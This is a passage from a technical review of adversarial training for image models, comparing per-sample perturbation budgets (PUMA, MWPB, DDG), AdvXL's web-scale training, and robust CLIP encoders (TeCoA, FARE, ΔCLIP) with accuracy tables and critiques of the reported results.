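| 20% by closeness of output scores | 73.56% | 31.92% |
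| 20% by change under alteration | 74.40% | 38.49% |

In this test, the selection rule from Ye and colleagues did no better than random selection, although it did ten points better in their own experiments. Neither team reports AutoAttack results for these models. The baselines are also weak. Rice and colleagues reached about 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network and early stopping, 17 points above the fully attacked model in the table. Asante and colleagues trained that model in under 19 minutes, so their method may only speed up the early part of training.

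Both methods should cut compute by about 60%, judging by the number of forward passes. Ye and colleagues measured a 22% saving in time, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53. Asante and colleagues measured a saving of 56% on CIFAR-100 but only 14% on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images. Their method took about 16 minutes on each dataset, while attacking every image took 36.63 minutes on CIFAR-100 and 18.73 on CIFAR-10, so something other than the method probably affected at least one of the full-attack timings.

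Both selection rules would work unchanged on images that the model sees only once, but neither team tried them with millions of generated images. A fair test there would compare against a model trained with attacks on every sample, and would use the compute saved by selection to train that model on additional generated images.

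## Setting a different perturbation budget for each sample

Maroto and Frossard propose PUMA as an alternative to removing hard images. It uses an existing model to set each image's perturbation budget before training starts, so it can work even if training uses each image only once.

### Why one budget may not suit every image

An attack can change what an image shows without changing its training label, and this is most likely for images close to another class. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), a larger budget pushes more images across the boundary into another class, where they mix with that class's unaltered images.

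*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* traces the problem to the min-max objective, which trains the model to give the same answer everywhere within the budget. Even a classifier that gave the true class probabilities for every input would not minimize that objective. In a one-dimensional example with known probabilities, training first moved the model closer to them, then away once the loss fell below a threshold set by how much the true probabilities change within the budget.

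A large budget also makes hard images much harder to classify. Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Prediction error on the 10,000 easiest training images was similar at every budget, but on the 10,000 hardest it rose sharply as the budget grew. Larger budgets also led to more memorization of hard images.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, only about 7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. PUMA weakens the attack on many more images than that because it relies on a model's class boundaries instead of human judgment.

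### How PUMA sets the budgets

PUMA has four steps:

1. Take a robust model, which Maroto and Frossard call the margin model, and estimate the margin m of every training image. If the model misclassifies the unaltered image, the margin is negative, and its size is the distance to the correct class.
2. Remove the images with the highest margins, about a fifth of the dataset in most of the experiments.
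3. Give each remaining image a budget equal to its margin, but no larger than ε and no smaller than −ε:

$$\varepsilon_i = \max\big(-\varepsilon,\ \min(m_i,\ \varepsilon)\big)$$

4. Train with these budgets. If a budget is negative, reverse the attack, so that it changes the image by up to |ε_i| to lower the loss.

The margins come from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary. It treats the network as linear around the current image. If c is the predicted class and f_k is the output score for class k, the estimated per-pixel distance to the boundary with class k is

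$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x)-f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_c(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient, because an attacker who moves every pixel value by d can change the difference in scores by d times that sum. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation there until the predicted class changes. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) gives the steps for the version that uses a different norm to limit the overall size of the change.

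DeepFool can miss the nearest decision boundary and so overestimate the margin. The AutoAttack score of Zhang and colleagues' TRADES model suggests that DeepFool failed to find a harmful perturbation within the budget for at least 8% of the test images.

The table shows what happens to three images when ε is 8/255. All distances are from the margin model's boundary.

| Margin | Ordinary attack | PUMA |
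|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | Moves up to 8/255 and stays at least 12/255 inside the correct class | The same |
| 3/255 | Can end up to 5/255 past the boundary | Moves up to 3/255, at most to the boundary |
| −2/255 | Starts on the wrong side and can move up to 8/255 further from the correct class | Moves up to 2/255 towards the correct class |

PUMA would remove the first image only if the pruning cut-off were below 20/255. The cut-off that Maroto and Frossard mention is 26/255.

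The ordinary TRADES attack increases the difference between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed images. That difference is already zero at the original image, so the reversed attack can't reduce it and has to lower the loss on the label instead.

### Higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10

With 1 million generated images and a ResNet-18, PUMA raised clean accuracy from 87.87% to 91.37%, while robust accuracy barely changed, at 58.53% compared with 58.57%. Most of the improvement came from the budgets. The margin model in the last row of the table was also trained on the generated images, while the one in the two rows above it was trained only on the original photographs.

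| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, all images | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Fixed budget, random 22% removed | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| PUMA budgets, all images | 89.91% | 58.18% |
| PUMA budgets, highest margins removed | 90.65% | 58.42% |
| The same, with the better margin model | 91.37% | 58.53% |

The budgets alone added 2.0 points of clean accuracy, and pruning added another 0.7. The differences in robust accuracy are too small to rank these runs, since repeated runs of some versions varied by about 0.3 points.

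Maroto and Frossard also tested which images benefit from different budgets. They removed the 22% of images that were easiest to classify, then changed the budgets only for images that a model had misclassified in every epoch, about 12% of the full dataset. Clean accuracy rose from 88.87% to 90.66% and robust accuracy from 57.40% to 58.15%. Using margin-based budgets for every image gave almost exactly the same result, so nearly all the benefit came from these hardest images. Giving them a flat budget of 1/255 produced about half the gain in clean accuracy.

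It isn't clear how much the reversed attack contributes, because none of the experiments replaced it with no attack. The natural comparison would be to leave misclassified images unattacked, as Balaji and colleagues do in IAAT.

Raising the upper limit on the budgets increases robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy, as usual. With limits of −6/255 and 6/255, clean accuracy was 91.54% and robust accuracy was 56.71%. At 10/255, they were 90.04% and 58.55%. Subtracting 1/255 from every margin, to allow for errors in the estimates, raised clean accuracy by 0.15 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.37 points.

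PUMA also raised clean accuracy with 200,000 and 10 million generated images. Heavier pruning eventually caused robustness to fall sharply, at about the same pruning ratio for every dataset size. Maroto and Frossard attribute this drop to errors in the margin estimates.

The best version needs a complete ordinary training run to produce the margin model, but the extra compute alone probably doesn't explain the result. When Wang and colleagues doubled both the length and the batch size of a WRN-28-10 run with 1 million generated images, clean accuracy rose only from 91.12% to 91.43%.

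### Better models give worse budgets

PUMA gave worse results with a more accurate and robust margin model, the opposite of what should happen if it worked by estimating the true margins. PUMA trained a ResNet-18 in every row below.

| Margin model | Its training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.65% | 58.42% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and the same 1 million generated images | 91.37% | 58.53% |
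| WRN-28 | CIFAR-10 and the same 1 million generated images | 90.65% | 57.37% |
| WRN-28 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million other generated images | 89.70% | 56.34% |
| WRN-70 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million other generated images | 88.83% | 54.80% |

Using margins from the largest network lowered robust accuracy by almost four points compared with ordinary TRADES. Maroto and Frossard conclude that the margin model should match the new model in both architecture and training data. Measuring the margins again with a PUMA-trained model didn't help either. The next model reached 91.20% clean and 58.24% robust accuracy.

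These results suggest that PUMA works mainly by weakening attacks on images that a particular network can't learn to classify robustly. Lee and Chung found that such images exist and are more common for smaller networks. A large network may handle an image easily and give it the full budget, even though a ResNet-18 would do better with a weaker attack. The experiment doesn't settle this, because changing the margin model also changes which images PUMA prunes.

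### Measuring margins during training

Maroto and Frossard also tried an online version that needs no separate margin model. For each image, the program does the following:

1. Run the ordinary attack and draw a straight line from the original image through the attacked one.
2. If the current model is still correct at the pruning cut-off along this line, discard the image.
3. Otherwise, search along the line for the largest distance between −ε and ε at which the model is correct, and use that as the budget. If there is none, use −ε.

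This version is well suited to a stream of new images. It stores nothing about each image, and its search takes few extra forward passes because each one halves the remaining range.

Without pruning, it worked fairly well, reaching 90.87% clean and 57.49% robust accuracy, compared with 89.91% and 58.18% for precomputed margins. Robustness is probably lower because the model misclassifies many images early in training, so they get very small or negative budgets.

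With pruning at 26/255, training collapsed to 14.87% clean accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Maroto and Frossard found that the cut-off removed too many images. Margins vary a lot early in training. An untrained model may, for example, answer "ship" for almost everything. It then classifies ships correctly even after large changes to the images, so the program discards them. Maroto and Frossard suggest not pruning in the first epochs. Removing a fixed share of each batch would also prevent the program from discarding nearly everything.

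### The test on ImageNet-21K

Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments used each generated image about 14 times. Only one experiment tested PUMA in nearly single-pass training. For it, Maroto and Frossard merged related ImageNet-21K categories into larger ones and kept 100 classes of broadly similar size, with 5.3 million images in total. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on 5.35 million draws from these images.

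DeepFool was too slow for this dataset because it needs a gradient for every class at every step. They replaced it with a procedure whose cost doesn't grow with the number of classes:

1. Check whether the margin model classifies the unaltered image correctly.
2. If it does, run PGD without a random start until the model makes a mistake. If it doesn't, run PGD in reverse until the model is correct.
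3. Search the line between the original and altered images for the point where the prediction changes.

On CIFAR-10, this gave roughly the same distribution of margins as DeepFool. It still takes a lot of compute. With ten attack steps and five search steps, one image would need up to about 26 forward passes, almost as many as the 27 in a TRADES training step.

| Training on ImageNet-21K, 100 classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
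|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 38.28% | 14.56% |
| PUMA budgets, no pruning | 43.69% | 13.05% |
| PUMA budgets, 10% removed | 44.66% | 7.22% |

The per-sample budgets raised clean accuracy by 5.4 points, more than on CIFAR-10, but lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points, a tenth of its value. Pruning then nearly halved the remaining robust accuracy and added only one more point of clean accuracy.

Maroto and Frossard attribute the loss to small margins, since more than 80% of the images had margins below 8/255. They suggest that larger models and longer training may be necessary. But the 80% figure mostly reflects the weakness of the model they used to measure the margins, the TRADES model in the first row, which failed on 85% of test images under attack. A margin below 8/255 means that an attack within the budget can make the model fail, so the two figures measure nearly the same thing. The same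 images would probably have larger margins under a better model.

We can use the same reasoning to roughly estimate how PUMA treated the training images. The estimates in the table come from applying the margin models' test results to both datasets.

| Treatment under PUMA | CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated | ImageNet-21K, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack (margin of at least 8/255) | 59% | 15% |
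| Weaker attack (margin between 0 and 8/255) | 29% | 24% |
| Reversed attack (negative margin) | 12% | 62% |

On ImageNet-21K, PUMA probably made most images easier instead of harder. Removing the 10% with the highest margins would then have left only about 5% of the remaining images with a full-strength attack. Even if exactly 20% of the margins had been above 8/255, the figure would have been 11%. A model trained on so few full-strength attacks is unlikely to resist them in testing.

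The result can't be explained directly by samples not being seen again, because PUMA had all its margins before training began. The short training run matters more, because it made only about a quarter as many draws as the CIFAR-10 runs, on images with 49 times as many pixels, and produced a weak margin model. Longer training might therefore help, as Maroto and Frossard suggest. A stronger margin model from another source is less certain to help, since such models lowered robustness on CIFAR-10.

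### Would AutoAttack give the same answer?

Maroto and Frossard measured robust accuracy only with C&W attacks. This is a serious gap, because C&W gave a badly wrong estimate of robustness for MMA, an earlier method with unequal budgets. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) set each image's budget to its margin under the current model. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) compared MMA with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-34-10. The paper's own method, MWPB, is in the last row and sets larger budgets for images that the model classifies confidently.

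| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.21% | 56.12% | 54.95% | 51.92% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 57.59% | 44.52% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 85.41% | 60.76% | 45.02% | 42.29% |
| MWPB | 86.82% | 59.18% | 57.36% | 54.16% |

MMA appeared 2.6 points more robust than ordinary PGD training under C&W, but it was 7.4 points less robust under AutoAttack. Like MMA, PUMA stops the attack at the boundary for images with small margins. PUMA may not share MMA's weakness, but matching the baseline under C&W is not enough to show that.

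The ImageNet-21K baseline may also be less robust than it appears. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES models sometimes score much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. This gap was more likely with small batches and many classes, and the ImageNet-21K runs used batches of 64 with 100 classes.

### Would a simpler change do as well?

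PUMA weakens attacks on average, and weaker attacks generally raise clean accuracy. Lowering the penalty weight β in TRADES also tends to raise it. Maroto and Frossard followed the settings of Wang and colleagues, who used β = 5, and don't report results for other values. When Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 5 to 1 in older experiments, clean accuracy rose by about five points and robust accuracy fell by six. PUMA's result on CIFAR-10 is far better than that, but Zhang and colleagues used a small network and no generated images, so the trade-off from lowering β may be milder in PUMA's setting.

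A change in the training schedule can also raise clean accuracy with little downside. Fakorede and colleagues trained with a budget of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, then switched to MWPB. The constant α controls how much the budgets differ between images, and at α = 0.1 they all lie between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255.

| Training (WRN-34-10) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
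| PGD training | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| Gentle start, nearly equal budgets (α = 0.1) | 88.93% | 51.67% |
| Unequal budgets, no gentle start | 84.39% | 53.87% |
| Gentle start, unequal budgets (α = 0.58) | 86.82% | 54.16% |

The gentle start with nearly equal budgets raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.25 points. This is similar to PUMA's improvement on CIFAR-10 but required no margin measurements.

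Random budgets would be another useful control. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the training budget at random from a range that includes zero. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave about 92% clean accuracy and 43–45% accuracy at 8/255. These figures aren't directly comparable with PUMA's because the training program was different. Shuffling PUMA's budgets among the images would show whether it matters which image gets which budget.

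There is some evidence that lowering the budget for low-confidence samples can improve both clean accuracy and robustness. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted each batch of 128 images by the model's confidence in the correct class. Lowering the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 for only the four images with the lowest confidence raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W by 0.41. Weakening the attack on all images would normally raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness. However, the experiments used single-step training, and the comparison didn't include AutoAttack.

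No one appears to have replicated PUMA independently. Maroto Morales's doctoral thesis, *The influence of data on adversarial robustness* (2024), presents the method again and also improves robust models by distillation, which trains a model on another model's predictions. Distillation from the margin model would be a fair comparison for PUMA, since both methods need an already trained model.

### Other budgets that need one visit

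Several methods choose the attack strength while the image is in the current batch. MWPB does it with one forward pass. If d is the predicted probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the wrong classes, the budget is

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha d}$$

With α = 0.58 and ε = 8/255, budgets range from about 4.5/255 for samples the model confidently misclassifies to 14.3/255 for samples it confidently classifies correctly. Adding MWPB to TRADES also raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.96% to 50.73% and barely changed its clean accuracy. This is better evidence of a gain in robustness than PUMA's results, although part of the gain could come from a larger average budget.

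DDG, the method of Zhao and colleagues, sets budgets by ranking the images in a batch by confidence instead of using probabilities. In a batch of 128, roughly the eight least confident images get 4/255, the eight most confident get 12/255 and the rest stay near 8/255. Removing these unequal budgets lowered clean accuracy from 82.67% to 81.70% and PGD-10 accuracy from 60.44% to 59.54%. But the complete method barely improved accuracy under AutoAttack, reaching 48.08% compared with 48.06% for the method it builds on.

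*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes friendly adversarial training, which looks for a change that makes the model misclassify the image but raises the loss as little as possible. It doesn't set a budget in advance. In effect, the attack stops soon after the image crosses the model's decision boundary.

Most of these methods use weaker attacks on badly misclassified images, but they treat easy images differently. PUMA removes the easiest ones, while MWPB and DDG attack them more strongly. Ye and colleagues leave most easy images unattacked and concentrate on images near the decision boundary, where PUMA would weaken the attack.

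The timing of these budgets is important in single-pass training. When data is repeated, an image that gets a poor budget based on an early model gets a better one on a later pass. If a single-pass run followed the schedule of Fakorede and colleagues, the first 73% of the images would get a budget of 4/255 and never a larger one.

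## Cheaper attacks for training on billions of images

A schedule that begins with weak attacks can also save compute. Wang, Li and colleagues used one in AdvXL, their method for adversarial training on web-scale datasets. AdvXL trains mostly on small images with one or two attack steps, then briefly on full-sized images with three.

### Small images first, stronger attacks last

AdvXL trains vision transformers, whose compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches in the image. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has 196 patches and a 112-pixel image has 49, so shrinking the image cuts compute to about a quarter. Using fewer attack steps reduces it further. By the earlier count of forward passes, an update takes 23 passes with PGD-10, nine with PGD-3, and five with PGD-1. Five passes on a 112-pixel image take about as much compute as 1.25 on a full-sized one. An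 ordinary training step on a full-sized image takes three passes, so an early adversarial step in AdvXL uses less than half as much compute.

The weaker attack keeps the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Its step size is also 4/255, so one step can move a pixel value from the original to the edge of the budget, but no later step corrects the direction.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested several ways to shrink the input, using a small transformer (ViT-B, 87 million parameters) trained on ImageNet. All runs ended with the same full-resolution stage.

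| Input in the first stage | Compute per draw | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block, a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

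Shrinking images worked better than dropping patches at the same compute, probably because a small image still shows the whole object. The study used 112-pixel images and then varied the number of attack steps in each stage.

| Steps in the first stage | Steps in the last stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
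| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |

Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled that stage's compute, by the paper's count, but robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%. In the last stage, the extra steps raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

The last stage is short but contributes a lot. Without it, the model had 68.5% clean accuracy and only 39.3% under PGD-20. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the last stage used about 60% as much compute as the first, and that spending the same compute on a longer first stage worked much worse. The 39.3% suggests that one-step training had not caused catastrophic overfitting, which would have left accuracy under PGD-20 close to zero.

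In these tests, both stages used the same ImageNet photographs, so every image first used with a weak attack was later used with a stronger one. That isn't true of the web-scale runs. In the longest, 99% of the draws come from the first stage, and most web images are never used with a three-step attack. The ablations can't show that the weak attack is good enough under those conditions, although the final scores suggest that it is.

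### Captions in place of class labels

Web images come with captions but no class labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder of an existing CLIP-style model to learn from the captions. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. Wang, Li and colleagues froze the text encoder's weights and trained a new image encoder to match its output for each image's caption.

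For a batch of n images with features h_i and captions with features t_i, all scaled to length one, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_i\cdot t_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The first term rewards the model for picking the right caption for each image out of all the captions in the batch. The second rewards it for picking the right image for each caption. The attack changes the images to raise this loss, which pushes each image away from its own caption and towards other people's captions. The optimiser then updates the image encoder on the altered images.

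This loss needs no per-sample history, because each image comes with its correct caption and the other captions in the batch serve as the wrong ones. A larger text encoder barely changed accuracy under PGD-20, which was 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% for a ViT-L trained on LAION-400M with the Base, Large and Huge encoders.

The text encoder, however, already learned how captions relate to images in an earlier, ordinary training run, so the model doesn't have to learn this from scratch during adversarial training.

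### The ImageNet result

The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters. It was trained on 5.12 billion draws from DataComp-1B at 84 pixels with two attack steps, then on 38.4 million draws at 224 pixels with three steps and 6.4 million at 336 pixels. The project's model list gives the training data as DataComp-1B and ImageNet, so training may have used each ImageNet image up to about 35 times.

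ViT-g reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 and 83.9% on clean images. The best earlier model reached 59.6% under attack and 78.9% on clean images. ViT-g also resisted kinds of attack it had not been trained against. Under attacks limited by the overall (L2) size of the change, it scored 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained against per-pixel attacks.

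Wang, Li and colleagues put the compute at 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 12 times that of the earlier record holder. Their figures are consistent with counting only forward passes, one per attack step and one for the update, and treating each multiply-add pair as a single operation. Counted in the same way as Bartoldson and colleagues' runs, the total is roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, about twice that of the CIFAR-10 record run.

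They also estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout training would have taken about 20 times as much compute. That is consistent with a run at 336 pixels, but at 224 pixels the patch counts give a factor of about eight.

The highest published ImageNet score appears to be the 71.54% that Wu, Huang and colleagues reached in 2025 with synthetic images. Its lead over AdvXL is small, and AdvXL's score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points because it comes from 5,000 test images.

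### More images or longer training?

AdvXL's web-scale runs used more distinct images than earlier runs, but they were also much longer. Wang, Li and colleagues separated these effects in one comparison, training the same ViT-L on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21K for the same number of image draws (rows two and four of the table). Uses per image are counted only for the first stage of training.

| Model | Dataset | First-stage draws | Uses per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
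|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 200 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 200 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 200 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 20 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 61 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 61 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 6.4 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
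| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 3.9 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With the same number of training samples drawn, the larger dataset, ImageNet-21K, raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. Longer training can't explain this gain, because the model, the attack and the number of updates were the same. Accuracy rose even though ImageNet makes up only about a tenth of ImageNet-21K, so the model saw far fewer images like those in the test.

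However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. ImageNet-21K has more images, but it also has more detailed labels, with about 19,000 classes instead of 1,000. Both runs also use each image many times (200 and 20, respectively), so they don't test the drop from 20 uses to one. Each figure comes from a single run.

Tripling the draws from ImageNet-21K then added 2.2 points, more than the tenfold increase in distinct images had. On ImageNet alone, longer training brought diminishing gains. This resembles the CIFAR-10 results of Wang, Pang and colleagues, where extra images helped largely because they kept longer training useful. Increasing model size also helped more on the larger dataset, with the move from ViT-L to ViT-H adding 0.2 points on ImageNet and 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K.

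The bottom two rows can't be broken down like this. Between the ViT-L runs on ImageNet-21K and LAION-400M, the number of draws tripled, captions replaced labels and web pictures replaced curated photographs. The last run gained another six points with a bigger model, twice the draws, a better-filtered dataset, smaller images and an extra attack step. Any of these could account for much of the gain. Training a ViT-H for 5.12 billion draws on LAION-400M would have helped separate them, since it would have kept the last run's model and length but used each image about 13 times.

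The better choice of network also depends on scale. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, beat ViT-B by 1.7 points when both were trained on ImageNet alone. With LAION-400M added, ConvNeXt-L was 3.7 points behind ViT-L.

### Brief fine-tuning with TeCoA and FARE

Training a robust image encoder from scratch takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead fine-tune an ordinary CLIP model on attacked images. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced, does this with ImageNet labels. It turns each of the 1,000 class names into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and trains the image encoder to match each attacked photograph to the right phrase.

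Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. It protects only the distinctions between ImageNet classes, so the features of everything else can drift. Its loss also ignores the length of the feature list, which other programs built on CLIP rely on. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels. It trains the new encoder φ to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder gave the unaltered one:

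$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{original}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

If this loss reached zero, the new encoder would match the old one on unaltered images and attacks would have no effect. The target comes from one extra forward pass through the frozen original encoder, so FARE can train on images that appear only once.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods with PGD-10 for only two passes through ImageNet. Each run processed about 2.6 million images, counting repeats, compared with 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training. They estimate that this used 0.2% of the original compute.

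### Attacks from the start: ΔCLIP

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked the images throughout CLIP training. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B in three stages.

| Stage | Draws | Image size | Attack steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 |

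Training used each image about 4.4 times on average. The first stage accounted for 89% of the image draws but, judging by patches and attack steps, only a little over half of the compute. As in AdvXL, the text encoder was pretrained and frozen. Half of the captions were machine-written replacements for the originals, and a second loss trained the model to produce captions. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

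The table compares ΔCLIP with the versions of TeCoA and FARE trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255. ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
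| ImageNet-R | 89.1% / 0% | 74.4% / 41.9% | 80.2% / 40.7% | 91.3% / 81.5% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% / 0% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% / 0% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP matched TeCoA's clean accuracy and was 17.5 points more robust, although ΔCLIP, unlike TeCoA, had not trained on ImageNet's labels. The gap was usually wider on other datasets. TeCoA lost almost half of CLIP's clean accuracy on ObjectNet and slightly more than half on Stanford Cars. The exception was EuroSAT, where all three robust models did badly and ΔCLIP was the least robust. This may be because satellite images look very little like most web pictures.

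The robust scores come from 1,000 images per dataset and two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with AdvXL's. Their sampling error is at most about 1.6 points, which is small enough to establish the large differences in the table.

The comparison isn't equal, though. ΔCLIP uses the H/14 network at 336 pixels, while TeCoA and FARE use L/14 at 224. Including the text encoder, CLIP models of these sizes have about 986 million and 428 million parameters. ΔCLIP was also trained with the better captions, the extra loss, a final stage at twice the budget and more than 2,000 times as many adversarial draws.

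### The same comparison at equal size

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, removed the differences in size and resolution by retraining FARE at 336 pixels and comparing it with an L-sized AdvXL encoder trained only on web images. Around each encoder they trained LLaVA in the usual way. LLaVA passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which then answers questions about the picture.

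The scores below are CIDEr scores averaged over two captioning datasets. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. The attack had a budget of 8/255.

| Image encoder | Adversarial training of the encoder | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, L | None | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| FARE, L | Two passes through ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 |
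| AdvXL, L | Web images | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXL, H | Web images | 100.0 | 44.2 |
| AdvXL, H | Web images, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 |

At the same network size, the web-trained encoder scored three times as high as FARE under attack and also did better on unaltered images. On question answering, it scored 25.9% under attack, compared with 14.2% for FARE. Model size therefore can't explain most of ΔCLIP's lead either.

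The last two rows show that AdvXL's final stage, fine-tuning on ImageNet, gives the model its record ImageNet score but makes it worse at describing pictures, with or without an attack. The short stage at full resolution seems to be useful itself, since ΔCLIP has two such stages on web images. The narrow range of ImageNet's pictures and labels probably causes the damage.

### Variety matters even in a small dataset

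Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that TeCoA and FARE severely overfit to ImageNet. It is more accurate to say that the models specialised in ImageNet and lost abilities that its pictures don't require. The versions they tested had trained on each photograph only twice, so the models can't have undergone robust overfitting of the kind seen on CIFAR-10, which needs dozens of passes.

An experiment by Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, supports this reading. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on attacked images from 1 million random LAION-400M image-caption pairs, slightly fewer images than ImageNet has. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses the captions and CLIP's own contrastive loss, and attacks with two steps at a budget of 1/255. The table gives averages over 14 datasets, with AutoAttack at the same budget.

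| Method | Training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| Contrastive loss with class names | ImageNet | 51.66% | 31.23% |
| AdvFLYP | 1 million web pairs | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with added penalties | 1 million web pairs | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The added penalties keep the features and predictions for an attacked image close to those for the unaltered image and to those of the original CLIP.

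Changing the loss alone didn't help. Training on ImageNet with machine-written captions helped, but less than training on web pairs. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from the web images and their captions. On ImageNet itself, however, an ImageNet-trained method did better, scoring 39.42% under PGD-10 compared with 31.15% for AdvFLYP with the penalties.

Xing and colleagues trained AdvFLYP until ten epochs passed without improvement, so the model saw every pair at least ten times rather than once. It still transferred to other datasets better than TeCoA. Both clean and robust accuracy rose steadily as they added more pairs.

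### More data without attacks

The original CLIP was trained on 400 million images and scored 0% under attack on every dataset in the ΔCLIP comparison. A large dataset evidently doesn't protect a model against gradient-based attacks unless training includes attacks.

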